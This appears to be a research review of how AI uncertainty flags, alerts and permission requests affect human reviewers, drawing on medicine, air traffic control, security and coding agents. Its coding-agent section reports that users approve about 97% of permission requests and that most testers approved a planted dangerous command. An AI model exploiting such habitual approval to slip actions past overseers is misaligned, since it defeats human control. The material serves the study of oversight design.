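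The underconfident AI resembles a model that flags too much. It often stated low confidence in answers that were right, and participants learned to discount those statements. This did no harm, because they could still tell an answer with 40% confidence, which was almost certainly right, from one with 10%. Reviewers can't make that distinction with a yes-or-no flag, so if they discount needless flags, they must also discount justified ones.

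Participants had an easier learning task than they would at work. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers were separated by a d′ of 4, far above the 1.5 in the running example. A participant who followed the scores perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. With a d′ of 1.5, the maximum would be 77%, and many surprising outcomes would be noise. Li and Steyvers also note that people would probably learn less if feedback were delayed or missing, and that their participants had no way to judge the answers independently.

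Occasional errors may be harder to adjust to than a steady bias. In a second part of their study, Zhou and colleagues gave new groups of 25 people 50 questions with feedback. People gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. For one group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but stated with certainty. For another, five were right but hedged. Both groups scored lower at first than people whose AI always hedged appropriately, partly because the wording misled them. The group that had seen confident wrong answers still scored lower on the last 30 questions, when the wording had become reliable.

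A few confident errors therefore seem to have done lasting damage, whereas experiments with alarms more often found that false alarms do wider harm. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who had lost all trust in the AI.

### Comparison with the alarm experiments

None of these experiments demonstrates a cry-wolf effect, because none varied the share of needless flags and then measured whether people stopped checking. The experiment with the underconfident AI came closest, since people learned to discount its doubts, but they had nothing to check. In the logic puzzles, people instead took needless flags too seriously and rejected correct suggestions.

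The evidence for false reassurance is stronger, though incomplete. People accepted plain answers about as readily as confident ones, and a diagram of the model's doubts reduced the use of outside sources. Students in the chemical plant experiments had seen how reliable a green light was, but readers who accept an unmarked sentence usually haven't seen how often such sentences are right. Nobody has yet shown directly that flagging some answers makes people check the unflagged ones less than they would without any flags.

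The studies of factuality labels and scores measured only attitudes, and in some of the alarm experiments people's ratings did not reflect changes in their behaviour. So a label that barely changes trust ratings could still change how often people open the source.

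## Evidence from alerts in daily professional work

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than an hour or two, made errors common, and deducted a few points for a mistake. Hospitals, control centres and software companies keep records of ordinary work covering months or years. True emergencies are rare there, and missing one can be fatal. If needless alerts wear people down slowly, the effect should appear in these records.

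Records of alerts at work show how people responded but seldom whether they were right. If doctors dismiss 95% of a system's alerts, the doctors may be tired or the alerts may be useless. High approval rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 30 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses exactly those 30 and so approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 dangerous actions. Someone else has to judge the requests to tell the two reviewers apart.

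### Reminders and drug alerts in primary care

Electronic health records warn clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and remind them when patients are due for vaccinations and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of these alerts at a network of health centres around New York City. The network's 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

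The researchers tested two explanations of alert fatigue. If it comes from overload, clinicians who receive more alerts, or more uninformative ones, should accept a smaller share. If it comes from growing used to an alert, acceptance should peak soon after the alert is introduced and then fall. There were more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so the researchers used the number of repeats to estimate how many were uninformative. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year.

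| Clinicians compared by | Reminders accepted, below the median | Reminders accepted, above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit (median 3.2) | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (median 26%) | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Visits per year (median 1,357) | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After adjustment for other factors, including how many illnesses the patients had, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The amount of work made no clear difference to acceptance.

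A decline that steep means extra reminders can reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 22% of them accepts 66 per 100 visits. By the study's estimate, a similar clinician with four per visit would accept about 15%, or 62 per 100 visits, and one with five would accept 11%, or 54. These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show what happens when one clinician starts getting more reminders. Patients who set off many reminders may also have more urgent problems, which a count of illnesses measures only roughly.

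Clinicians who had dismissed a drug alert the first time dismissed 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58% for those who had accepted it. Dismissing a repeat isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has good reason to dismiss the same warning at the next prescription.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians grew used to alerts over the months. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of the six new reminders they could follow for long enough. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six is a small sample, and an earlier study by Embi and Leonard (2012) found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over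 36 weeks.

The New York data can't show which overrides were mistakes. In a smaller study cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts judged overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence than any override rate that needless alerts cause errors, though it is also only a correlation.

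Override rates can also fall even if people are no more attentive to alerts. At a children's hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If 50 of every 100 alerts had been ones that everybody overrode, removing them would leave 43 overrides among 50 alerts, or 86%, even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts as before.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued doesn't settle the matter either. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Others quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. The New York reminders usually appeared at that moment too, so bad timing may explain some of their low acceptance.

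### Radiologists in three departments

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed what professionals do before they dismiss an AI's result. They spent ten months with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. The AI's result differed from their opinion in most of the cases observed.

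Chest radiologists, who search CT scans for small growths in the lungs, investigated these disagreements by scrolling through neighbouring images, adjusting the contrast and looking at earlier scans. They regularly changed their diagnosis. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings.

Breast radiologists mostly glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. The AI often marked harmless scars and calcium deposits, and each radiologist had more than 100 patients a day, with under three minutes for each. After years of such marks, several thought checking them was a waste of time. They also did not take the absence of a mark as a reason to cancel a biopsy if an area worried them.

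In the third department, radiologists judged the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with standard images. The AI's estimate differed from theirs in about two thirds of cases. When it did, the radiologists could do little except look at the same X-ray again, which gave them no new information. They rarely changed their estimate.

The breast department looks like a case of the cry-wolf effect, but the chest radiologists also saw many extra marks and kept checking them. They had more reason to check, because hundreds of harmless white spots on a CT scan can resemble a growth, they were afraid of missing a real growth, and the scan let them examine a mark from several sides. As in the chemical plant experiments, people seem to keep checking imprecise alarms if a check is informative and they have time for it. The three departments differed in many ways, so the comparison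 can't show which difference mattered most.

It is also unclear whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the AI's marks, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term records of patients' health. In one case they describe, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area that the AI had not marked. A second radiologist judged the area benign on the new images, so the woman might have avoided the visit if the first radiologist had taken the absence of a mark into account.

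### Mammograms marked normal, suspicious or neither

A more recent system warns radiologists far less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each chose whether to use the AI. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

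| AI's result | Share of women | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
| No mark | About 39% | 30 seconds |
| Warning triggered | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

The unmarked mammograms are in effect abstentions, because the AI's confidence was too low to classify them as normal or suspicious. The warning is a flag, but the radiologist sees it only after judging the mammograms unsuspicious. The AI then marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

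The AI triggered 3,959 warnings, and radiologists saw 2,233 of them. They accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. So at least 9% of the warnings that radiologists saw were correct, and the share may be higher because some of the 1,156 rejected warnings may have concerned real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

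The German radiologists accepted nearly half of these warnings, though perhaps only one in ten was correct. The American breast radiologists dismissed most of the marks they saw. One likely reason for the difference is that the German warnings were rare, appearing for about one woman in 117. They also appeared only when the AI disagreed with the radiologist, so nobody had to dismiss a mark on an area they had already reported. But the tools, countries and years also differed, and nobody has compared the two designs directly.

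The "normal" tag allows a rough test of over-reliance. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women with this tag in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the report, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, but they recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%). With only 45 cancers in total, the difference in detection could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, which could have affected these unadjusted counts.

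The shorter reading times don't settle the question, because mammograms that an AI tags as normal are probably quicker to read even without the tag, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the comparison group. If the tag did cause radiologists to miss some cancers, the benefits of using the AI appear to have outweighed that harm. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

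### Air traffic controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic control systems sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) report in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that some collisions have been blamed partly on controllers who had stopped heeding these alerts. They looked for this effect in radar records of 497 alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how long the controller took to respond.

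About 47% of the alerts were false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference version of the study, reports that facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. There seemed to be no cry-wolf effect.

False alarms made the students in Dixon and colleagues' laboratory study much slower to respond to true alarms, although their aid was about as precise as the controllers' alerts. But the students were busy with a joystick task, so they relied on the alarm to know when to look at the gauge. A controller's main job is to watch the traffic, and controllers had usually seen a conflict, and often responded to it, before the alert sounded.

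A reviewer who reads every AI answer closely is in a position like the controller's, and needless flags may do little harm. A reviewer who looks closely only at flagged answers is more like the students. The comparison between facilities would also have missed the effect if false alerts had slowed controllers equally at all five.

Other estimates of false alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route aircraft were needless. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller ignored could count as a nuisance. This makes the estimates unsuitable for testing whether controllers ignore true alerts.

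Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of operation of a West African air traffic control system and judged 313 of them false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). Controllers there had other tools for anticipating conflicts, but the researchers warn that frequent false alerts could lead people to disregard the system. The records include only two true alerts, far too few to show whether that had happened.

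### Security alerts that nobody can check one by one

In computer security, true alerts are even rarer. Ndichu and colleagues cite a figure of one true attack per 10,000 daily alerts, which comes from a study by Yang and colleagues. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to find one attack.

Analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, skimming for the most severe, or trusting the tool's severity score. These habits can cause them to miss real attacks, but nobody could investigate every alert in such a stream. A log showing that analysts ignored most alerts would therefore be weak evidence of how carefully they treat the rest.

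Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which an analyst reaches no decision. They cite industry reports as evidence that backlogs are growing in company security teams. They also cite a study by Alahmadi and colleagues as evidence that constant false alarms worsen analysts' decisions, but this evidence consists of analysts' own impressions. Yang and colleagues provide a firmer figure, though it measures the alerts rather than the analysts.

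Long-term evidence is scarce for ordinary computer users too. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of responses to security warnings. None tested whether changes in behaviour lasted or formally measured whether people's trust matched the reliability of the warnings.

Some tools reduce the number of alerts by grouping similar ones. DeepCASE, for example, compares the events that led up to each alert and lets an analyst judge a whole group at once. In a test that included real company data, it reduced analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. The result does not show whether analysts then examine the remaining alerts more carefully.

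### Permission requests from coding agents

AI agents that write software also frequently ask for human attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

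The same people can evidently be critical when a question seems worth their attention. A plan sets the direction of the work, while a single command is usually routine. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Reviewing a plan can also create false confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

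Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. That second rate is slightly above the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse.

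The researchers knew which command was dangerous, so they could tell when an approval was a mistake, which an approval rate alone does not show. The test suggests that much of the approval was habit. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in a session. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

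Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half the users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Such rules remove routine requests, so a larger share of the remaining ones should deserve a refusal, but users still approved 97% of them.

People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble.

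Growing trust is only one explanation. Manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked, a possibility Anthropic raises in text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026). Users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Interruptions may be more common partly because there is more to interrupt when an agent runs without approval.

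The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, which resembles abstaining. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These counts don't show how many of the questions were necessary, or whether users answered them more carefully than they answered permission requests.

### Volume, repetition and precision

The table sets the main records side by side.

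| Alert | How often it appears | Precision | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders in primary care | About 3 per visit | Not measured | Accepted about 20% |
| Drug alerts in primary care | About 0.7 per visit | Not measured | Accepted under 1% |
| Mammography warnings | 1 woman in 117 | At least 0.09 | Accepted 48% |
| Air traffic conflict alerts | 497 in the sample | 0.53 | No more late or missed responses where false alerts were more common |
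| Security alerts | Too many to check singly | About 0.0001 | Suppressed or skimmed many |
| Coding agent's permission requests | Before most actions, by default | Not measured | Refused 3% |

Where alerts are frequent, people tend to respond to them less. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* extends this pattern to wearable monitors. It reports that 30 of 48 studies on alerts found mainly negative effects, and that some staff switched alarms off. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the volume of alerts. Frequent alerts are also often imprecise, so a low response rate may be appropriate. An older review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship across studies between the number of drug alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

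The evidence on repetition is more consistent. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, security teams save work by grouping similar alerts, and users of coding agents write rules to avoid answering the same question again. If a model flags the same standard clause in 50 contracts, its reviewer has to make the same decision 50 times. When the wording and context are identical, one careful check could settle all 50. But a rule written for harmless cases may also cover a harmful one. Many of the rules that Claude Code users wrote allowed any program in a given language to run, whatever it did.

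No single level of precision separates the alerts that people heeded from those they ignored. Radiologists took mammography warnings seriously at a precision that may have been close to 0.1, and controllers kept responding when nearly half of their alerts were false. In both cases people could quickly check an alert against what was on the screen, and a miss could be fatal. Drug alerts can also warn of fatal mistakes, yet clinicians dismissed almost all of them. Without knowing the precision of those alerts, nobody can tell how many of the dismissals were errors.

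## Choosing a threshold for a real reviewer

For a reviewer who checks every flag, the best threshold depends only on the base rate of errors, the quality of the doubt score, and the relative harm of missing an error and flagging a correct answer. Many clinicians and users of coding agents are much less diligent in responding to alerts. If they also respond less when more of the alerts are false, a low threshold, which flags more answers, can lead them to catch fewer errors than a higher one.

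### When compliance depends on precision

The running example has 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Suppose that reviewers choose flags to check at random, that the share they check equals the flags' precision, and that a check always exposes a wrong answer. This rule, called probability matching, is only an assumption about how reviewers behave. Many people in the alarm experiments followed an all-or-nothing rule instead, so the table adds a reviewer who checks every flag and one who ignores all flags when their precision is below 0.3. The last three columns give the number of errors each reviewer finds.

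| Threshold | Flags | Precision | Checks every flag | Checks a share equal to precision | Checks all flags if precision is at least 0.3, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 362 | 0.23 | 84 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 0.45 | 50 | 23 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 21 | 0.74 | 16 | 12 | 16 |

The reviewer who checks every flag finds the most errors at the lowest threshold. The matching reviewer does best at the middle one, by a narrow margin, and makes 50 checks instead of 84. This reviewer finds about 23 errors at any threshold between 1.0 and 1.5. The third reviewer does best at a threshold of about 0.9, where precision is just above 0.3, and finds 73 errors there. The model, doubt score and costs are the same in all three cases, so the best threshold differs only because the reviewers behave differently.

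A developer can therefore compare thresholds by measuring compliance at each. If the model flags *H* wrong answers and *F* right ones, and reviewers check a share *c* of the flags, then with a miss counted as 9 and a needless check as 1, the flags reduce the total penalty by

*c* × (9*H* − *F*).

If reviewers check every flag, the reduction is 479 at a threshold of 0.5 and 390 at 1.5. The lower threshold is better as long as the share of flags they check there is at least 81% of the share they check at the higher one. If they check 95% of the flags at 1.5 and 70% at 0.5, the reductions are 370 and 335, so the developer should choose 1.5. If they instead check 85% at 0.5, the reduction there is 407, and the lower threshold is better.

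The experiments don't show whether a given team will fall above or below 81%. Busy students in the chemical plant mostly kept checking alarms with a precision of 0.30 and mostly ignored those with a precision of 0.10, and the flags at a threshold of 0.5 have a precision between the two. The strictest threshold is easier to rule out, because it beats the middle one only if compliance at 1.5 is less than about 35% of compliance at 2.5.

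How reviewers treat unflagged answers can also change the result. A reviewer without flags who checks a fifth of the answers at random will find 20 errors. If the same reviewer is given flags at a threshold of 2.5 and responds by checking only the 21 flagged answers, they will find 16. They do 179 fewer checks, but more errors reach the client than without flags.

### Limited attention and fatigue

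Compliance may also fall when there are too many flags, however precise they are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this possibility with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. A program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th request.

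| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds of them. But no people took part, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If a reviewer tired more slowly, sending every action might be safest. The percentages also depend on the unusual set of actions, in which 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking. In ordinary use, where most requests are harmless, the safest share to send would presumably be much lower.

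Earlier models of deferral already included tiredness. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, a system that learns when to hand cases to a person whose accuracy rises as they warm up, then declines. Only deferred cases tire the person, so each deferral makes the next one slightly riskier. The designer sets a minimum and a maximum number of deferrals, and the system chooses which cases to defer within those limits. On a set of everyday photographs, its average accuracy across levels of coverage was 0.8 points above the best rival method when the simulated expert hardly tired, and 5.0 points above it when the expert tired quickly.

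These experts were simulated too, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading. In that study, readers' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. A drop of this size would change the best threshold in the running example only moderately. Suppose that checks expose an average of 72% of wrong answers instead of all of them. A check takes 10 minutes and a caught error saves 100, so checking an answer is worthwhile when

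chance of being wrong × 0.72 × 100 > 10.

The model should then flag answers with more than a 14% chance of being wrong, instead of 10%. The best threshold rises from 0.75 to about 1.0, and the number of flags falls from 281 to 212. If checks exposed only 36% of errors, the best threshold would be about 1.6, with roughly 100 flags. So only severe fatigue justifies a very strict threshold, unless fatigue also makes reviewers skip flags altogether.

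Reviewers also differ in how much work they can take on and in the mistakes they tend to make. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system for teams that review possible fraud. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. Managers set these limits and can change them when somebody is away. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It assumes that analysts remain equally accurate until they reach their limits, so it can't show where those limits should be.

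### Estimating the policy from people's decisions

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured human behaviour instead of making assumptions about it. They asked each of 1,501 people to judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. With each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had calibrated these estimates against known answers. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate judgements.

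For each probability *x* that the AI stated, the researchers calculated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing *x*. An AI that decides alone will be right with probability *x* if it calls the statement true and 1 − *x* if it calls it false. The best policy therefore lets the AI decide whenever the larger of these two numbers exceeds *V*(*x*). At *x* = 0.5, the AI would be right half the time and people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, people did worse than the AI would have done alone, even though they could see its estimate.

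The researchers then tested their predictions on about 2,000 new participants. The table shows the share of statements judged correctly, including those the AI decided alone.

| Who decides | AI's estimate shown | AI's estimate hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | 72.3% | 68.9% |

The AI would have been right 73.3% of the time if it had decided every case alone. People improved accuracy somewhat on cases where the AI was uncertain but reduced it where the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own impressions too much. They overruled the AI too often on confident cases even though they put less effort into them, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds.

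In terms of flags, the best policy is for reviewers to leave all unflagged answers alone. That suited people who were right only 69% of the time without help, in a task where both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A lawyer who can open the contract will usually be more accurate than the model, even on its high-confidence answers. The lawyer would leave unflagged answers alone to save time, and the threshold should depend on how much harm a missed error would do.

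The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, so earlier flags should not affect how they handle the next one. This assumption rules out a cry-wolf effect. The predictions for all five policies came within 1.6 percentage points of the results, which supports the assumption for sessions of 40 statements. A reviewer who sees flags every day for months could behave differently, so an organisation would have to remeasure *V*(*x*) at each flag rate it was considering.

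### Showing or hiding the prediction

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Other experiments support hiding the estimates. The wildlife judges and the clinicians both did better when they couldn't see the predictions on deferred cases. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which more precise AI information reduced people's effort by nearly 40% and less precise information led to better decisions.

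The form of the prediction may explain much of the disagreement. A fact-checker who reads that a statement has a 55% chance of being true can see that the prediction is little better than a guess. The wildlife judges saw only a verdict, and the clinicians saw scores that the researchers had selected because most were wrong. It seems reasonable to show an uncertain prediction if it comes with a calibrated probability, and to hide it if it is only a verdict. This is an inference from different tasks, since none of these experiments compared the two forms directly.

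Hiding the AI's answer is less attractive when the reviewer would have to produce one from scratch, as the annotators did when the stricter AI left out boxes around faces. Organisations that require a person to decide every case have more reason to show the prediction. When fact-checkers had to decide every case themselves, seeing the AI's estimates raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

### Why fixed reliability rules fail

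A developer who can't measure reviewers' behaviour might prefer a simple rule, such as that an aid should be at least 70% reliable. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked for such a rule when considering whether to put a tool called Conflict Probe on controllers' main radar screens. The tool predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close, and controllers thought it gave too many false alerts.

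*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the FAA, analysed 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. The researchers estimated that an aid begins to help at 65% reliability, close to the earlier 70%, but their 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, the researchers could not have calculated a crossover.

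Rein and colleagues also could not say whether Conflict Probe met the standard. Its best version was 96% reliable if they counted as a success every pair of aircraft that passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet without a conflict or an alert. Most of those pairs would never have worried a controller, and if they were left out, reliability fell to 19%. The same choice arises with AI answers. At a threshold of 0.75, the model in the running example is 77% reliable if unflagged right answers count as successes, and 25% reliable if they are left out.

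Precision avoids this problem because it doesn't count correct silences. But the FAA researchers found no significant relation between an aid's precision and how much it helped, so their data offered no precision cutoff to copy. Because they compared very different tasks, precision may still matter a great deal within one task, as it did in the chemical plant.

A later experiment suggests that a fixed rule might have led the FAA to reject a useful tool. In *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight controllers use Conflict Probe in simulated traffic. A technical fault made its alerts less reliable than planned in many sessions, but controllers still used the tool when it was on the main radar screen, and it improved their performance. Eight people are too few to set a new standard, but the result fits the records of controllers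 who kept responding to real alerts even though nearly half of all alerts were false.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

Without a fixed rule, a developer has to set the threshold from measurements of the model and its reviewers. Each step below has some support, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

To estimate the base rate and d′, experts label a random sample of answers from ordinary work, including those the model would have withheld. The sample must be large enough to contain many errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about 30 errors, and an estimated hit rate of 77% will have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about 8 points.

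The labels need checking as well. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. The model's apparent error rate was 13.6%, but if its other errors were similar, the true rate would be closer to 5%. Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error, and managers about which flags are needed. Turan had a language model label the 125 agent actions while playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It called 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

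**The threshold depends on how bad a miss is relative to a needless check.** The formula comes from decision theory, but the organisation must supply this ratio, and a rough range is a useful start. In the running example, if a miss is 5 times as bad as a needless check, the best threshold is about 1.1 and the model flags about 180 answers. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best threshold is about 0.2 and the model flags about 460. Managers who disagree over the ratio can compare those two workloads and say which they would accept. The ratio should also account for checks that fail to expose an error.

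The developer should choose a threshold that gives reviewers time to check every flag. At 10 minutes a check, the 281 flags at a threshold of 0.75 take about 47 hours. If the team has only 25 hours, it can make 150 checks, and the developer should raise the threshold to about 1.28 so that reviewers don't have to choose among flags at random. This calculation doesn't assume that reviewers tire. Reserving extra time may help them stay alert, but that is an inference, supported by the simulations and by the New York clinicians who accepted fewer reminders when they received more. No study shows how many AI flags a person can check carefully in a day.

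The developer can measure compliance and reliance by comparing how reviewers work with and without flags. For a trial period, the developer randomly assigns batches of work to two or three thresholds and to a version with no flags. The model also scores the answers in the version without flags, but nobody sees the scores. If reviewers check 30% of high-doubt answers in the version without flags and 80% in a version with them, the flags have raised checking by 50 percentage points. If they check 20% of low-doubt answers in the version without flags and 5% in a version with them, they have come to rely on the absence of a flag.

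Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler used the same kind of unaided baseline. The developer should look at each reviewer's figures as well as the average, since experts and novices may react differently. Students in the laboratory changed their behaviour within a single session, so a trial should probably last several weeks, though that length is a guess. The developer can then put the measured compliance into the formula *c* × (9*H* − *F*) for each threshold and subtract the loss from any extra needless checks on unflagged answers.

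Planting known errors among unflagged answers could test whether a reviewer notices mistakes. Activity logs only show whether the reviewer opened a source. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its test, and airports insert artificial weapons into X-ray images. Extending the method to unflagged AI answers is reasonable, but its usefulness there is an inference from these examples.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 3 of 10, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If a team catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. The planted errors should include plausible mistakes of the kind the model repeats in every sample. Planting too many would distort the result by making reviewers unusually watchful. At a threshold of 0.75, ten extra errors would raise the error rate among unflagged answers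 from 3.2% to 4.5%. Before the work leaves the organisation, someone must also remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

**Graded flags are worth considering.** In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 72.5% when each AI estimate was placed in one of three bands and 72.3% when it was given as an exact probability, so three levels can convey most of the useful information. It is less clear whether they let a developer lower the threshold safely. Controllers in the experiment by Willems and colleagues found an excess of yellow, lower-level alerts distracting. In a dissertation on alerts for aircraft conflicts, Colcombe found that graded alerts did not offset the harm a lower threshold did to people's other tasks. Wickens supervised the dissertation, so it may overlap with the cockpit experiments that he and Colcombe published.

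The chemical plant results were more favourable when people could check an alarm quickly, and a yellow flag saves no time if it requires the same ten-minute check as a red one. A second grade is therefore most promising when it prompts a short check, such as opening one cited page, and when the developer counts it against the flag budget.

**The threshold should be reset when the model or the cases change.** Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access in their fact-checking task. The best share of statements to send to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving them would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The estimate used no new participants, so it assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they had to the old one's. The arithmetic of base rates is enough to show that the threshold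 must be recalculated, but measuring the new compliance rate requires a new trial.

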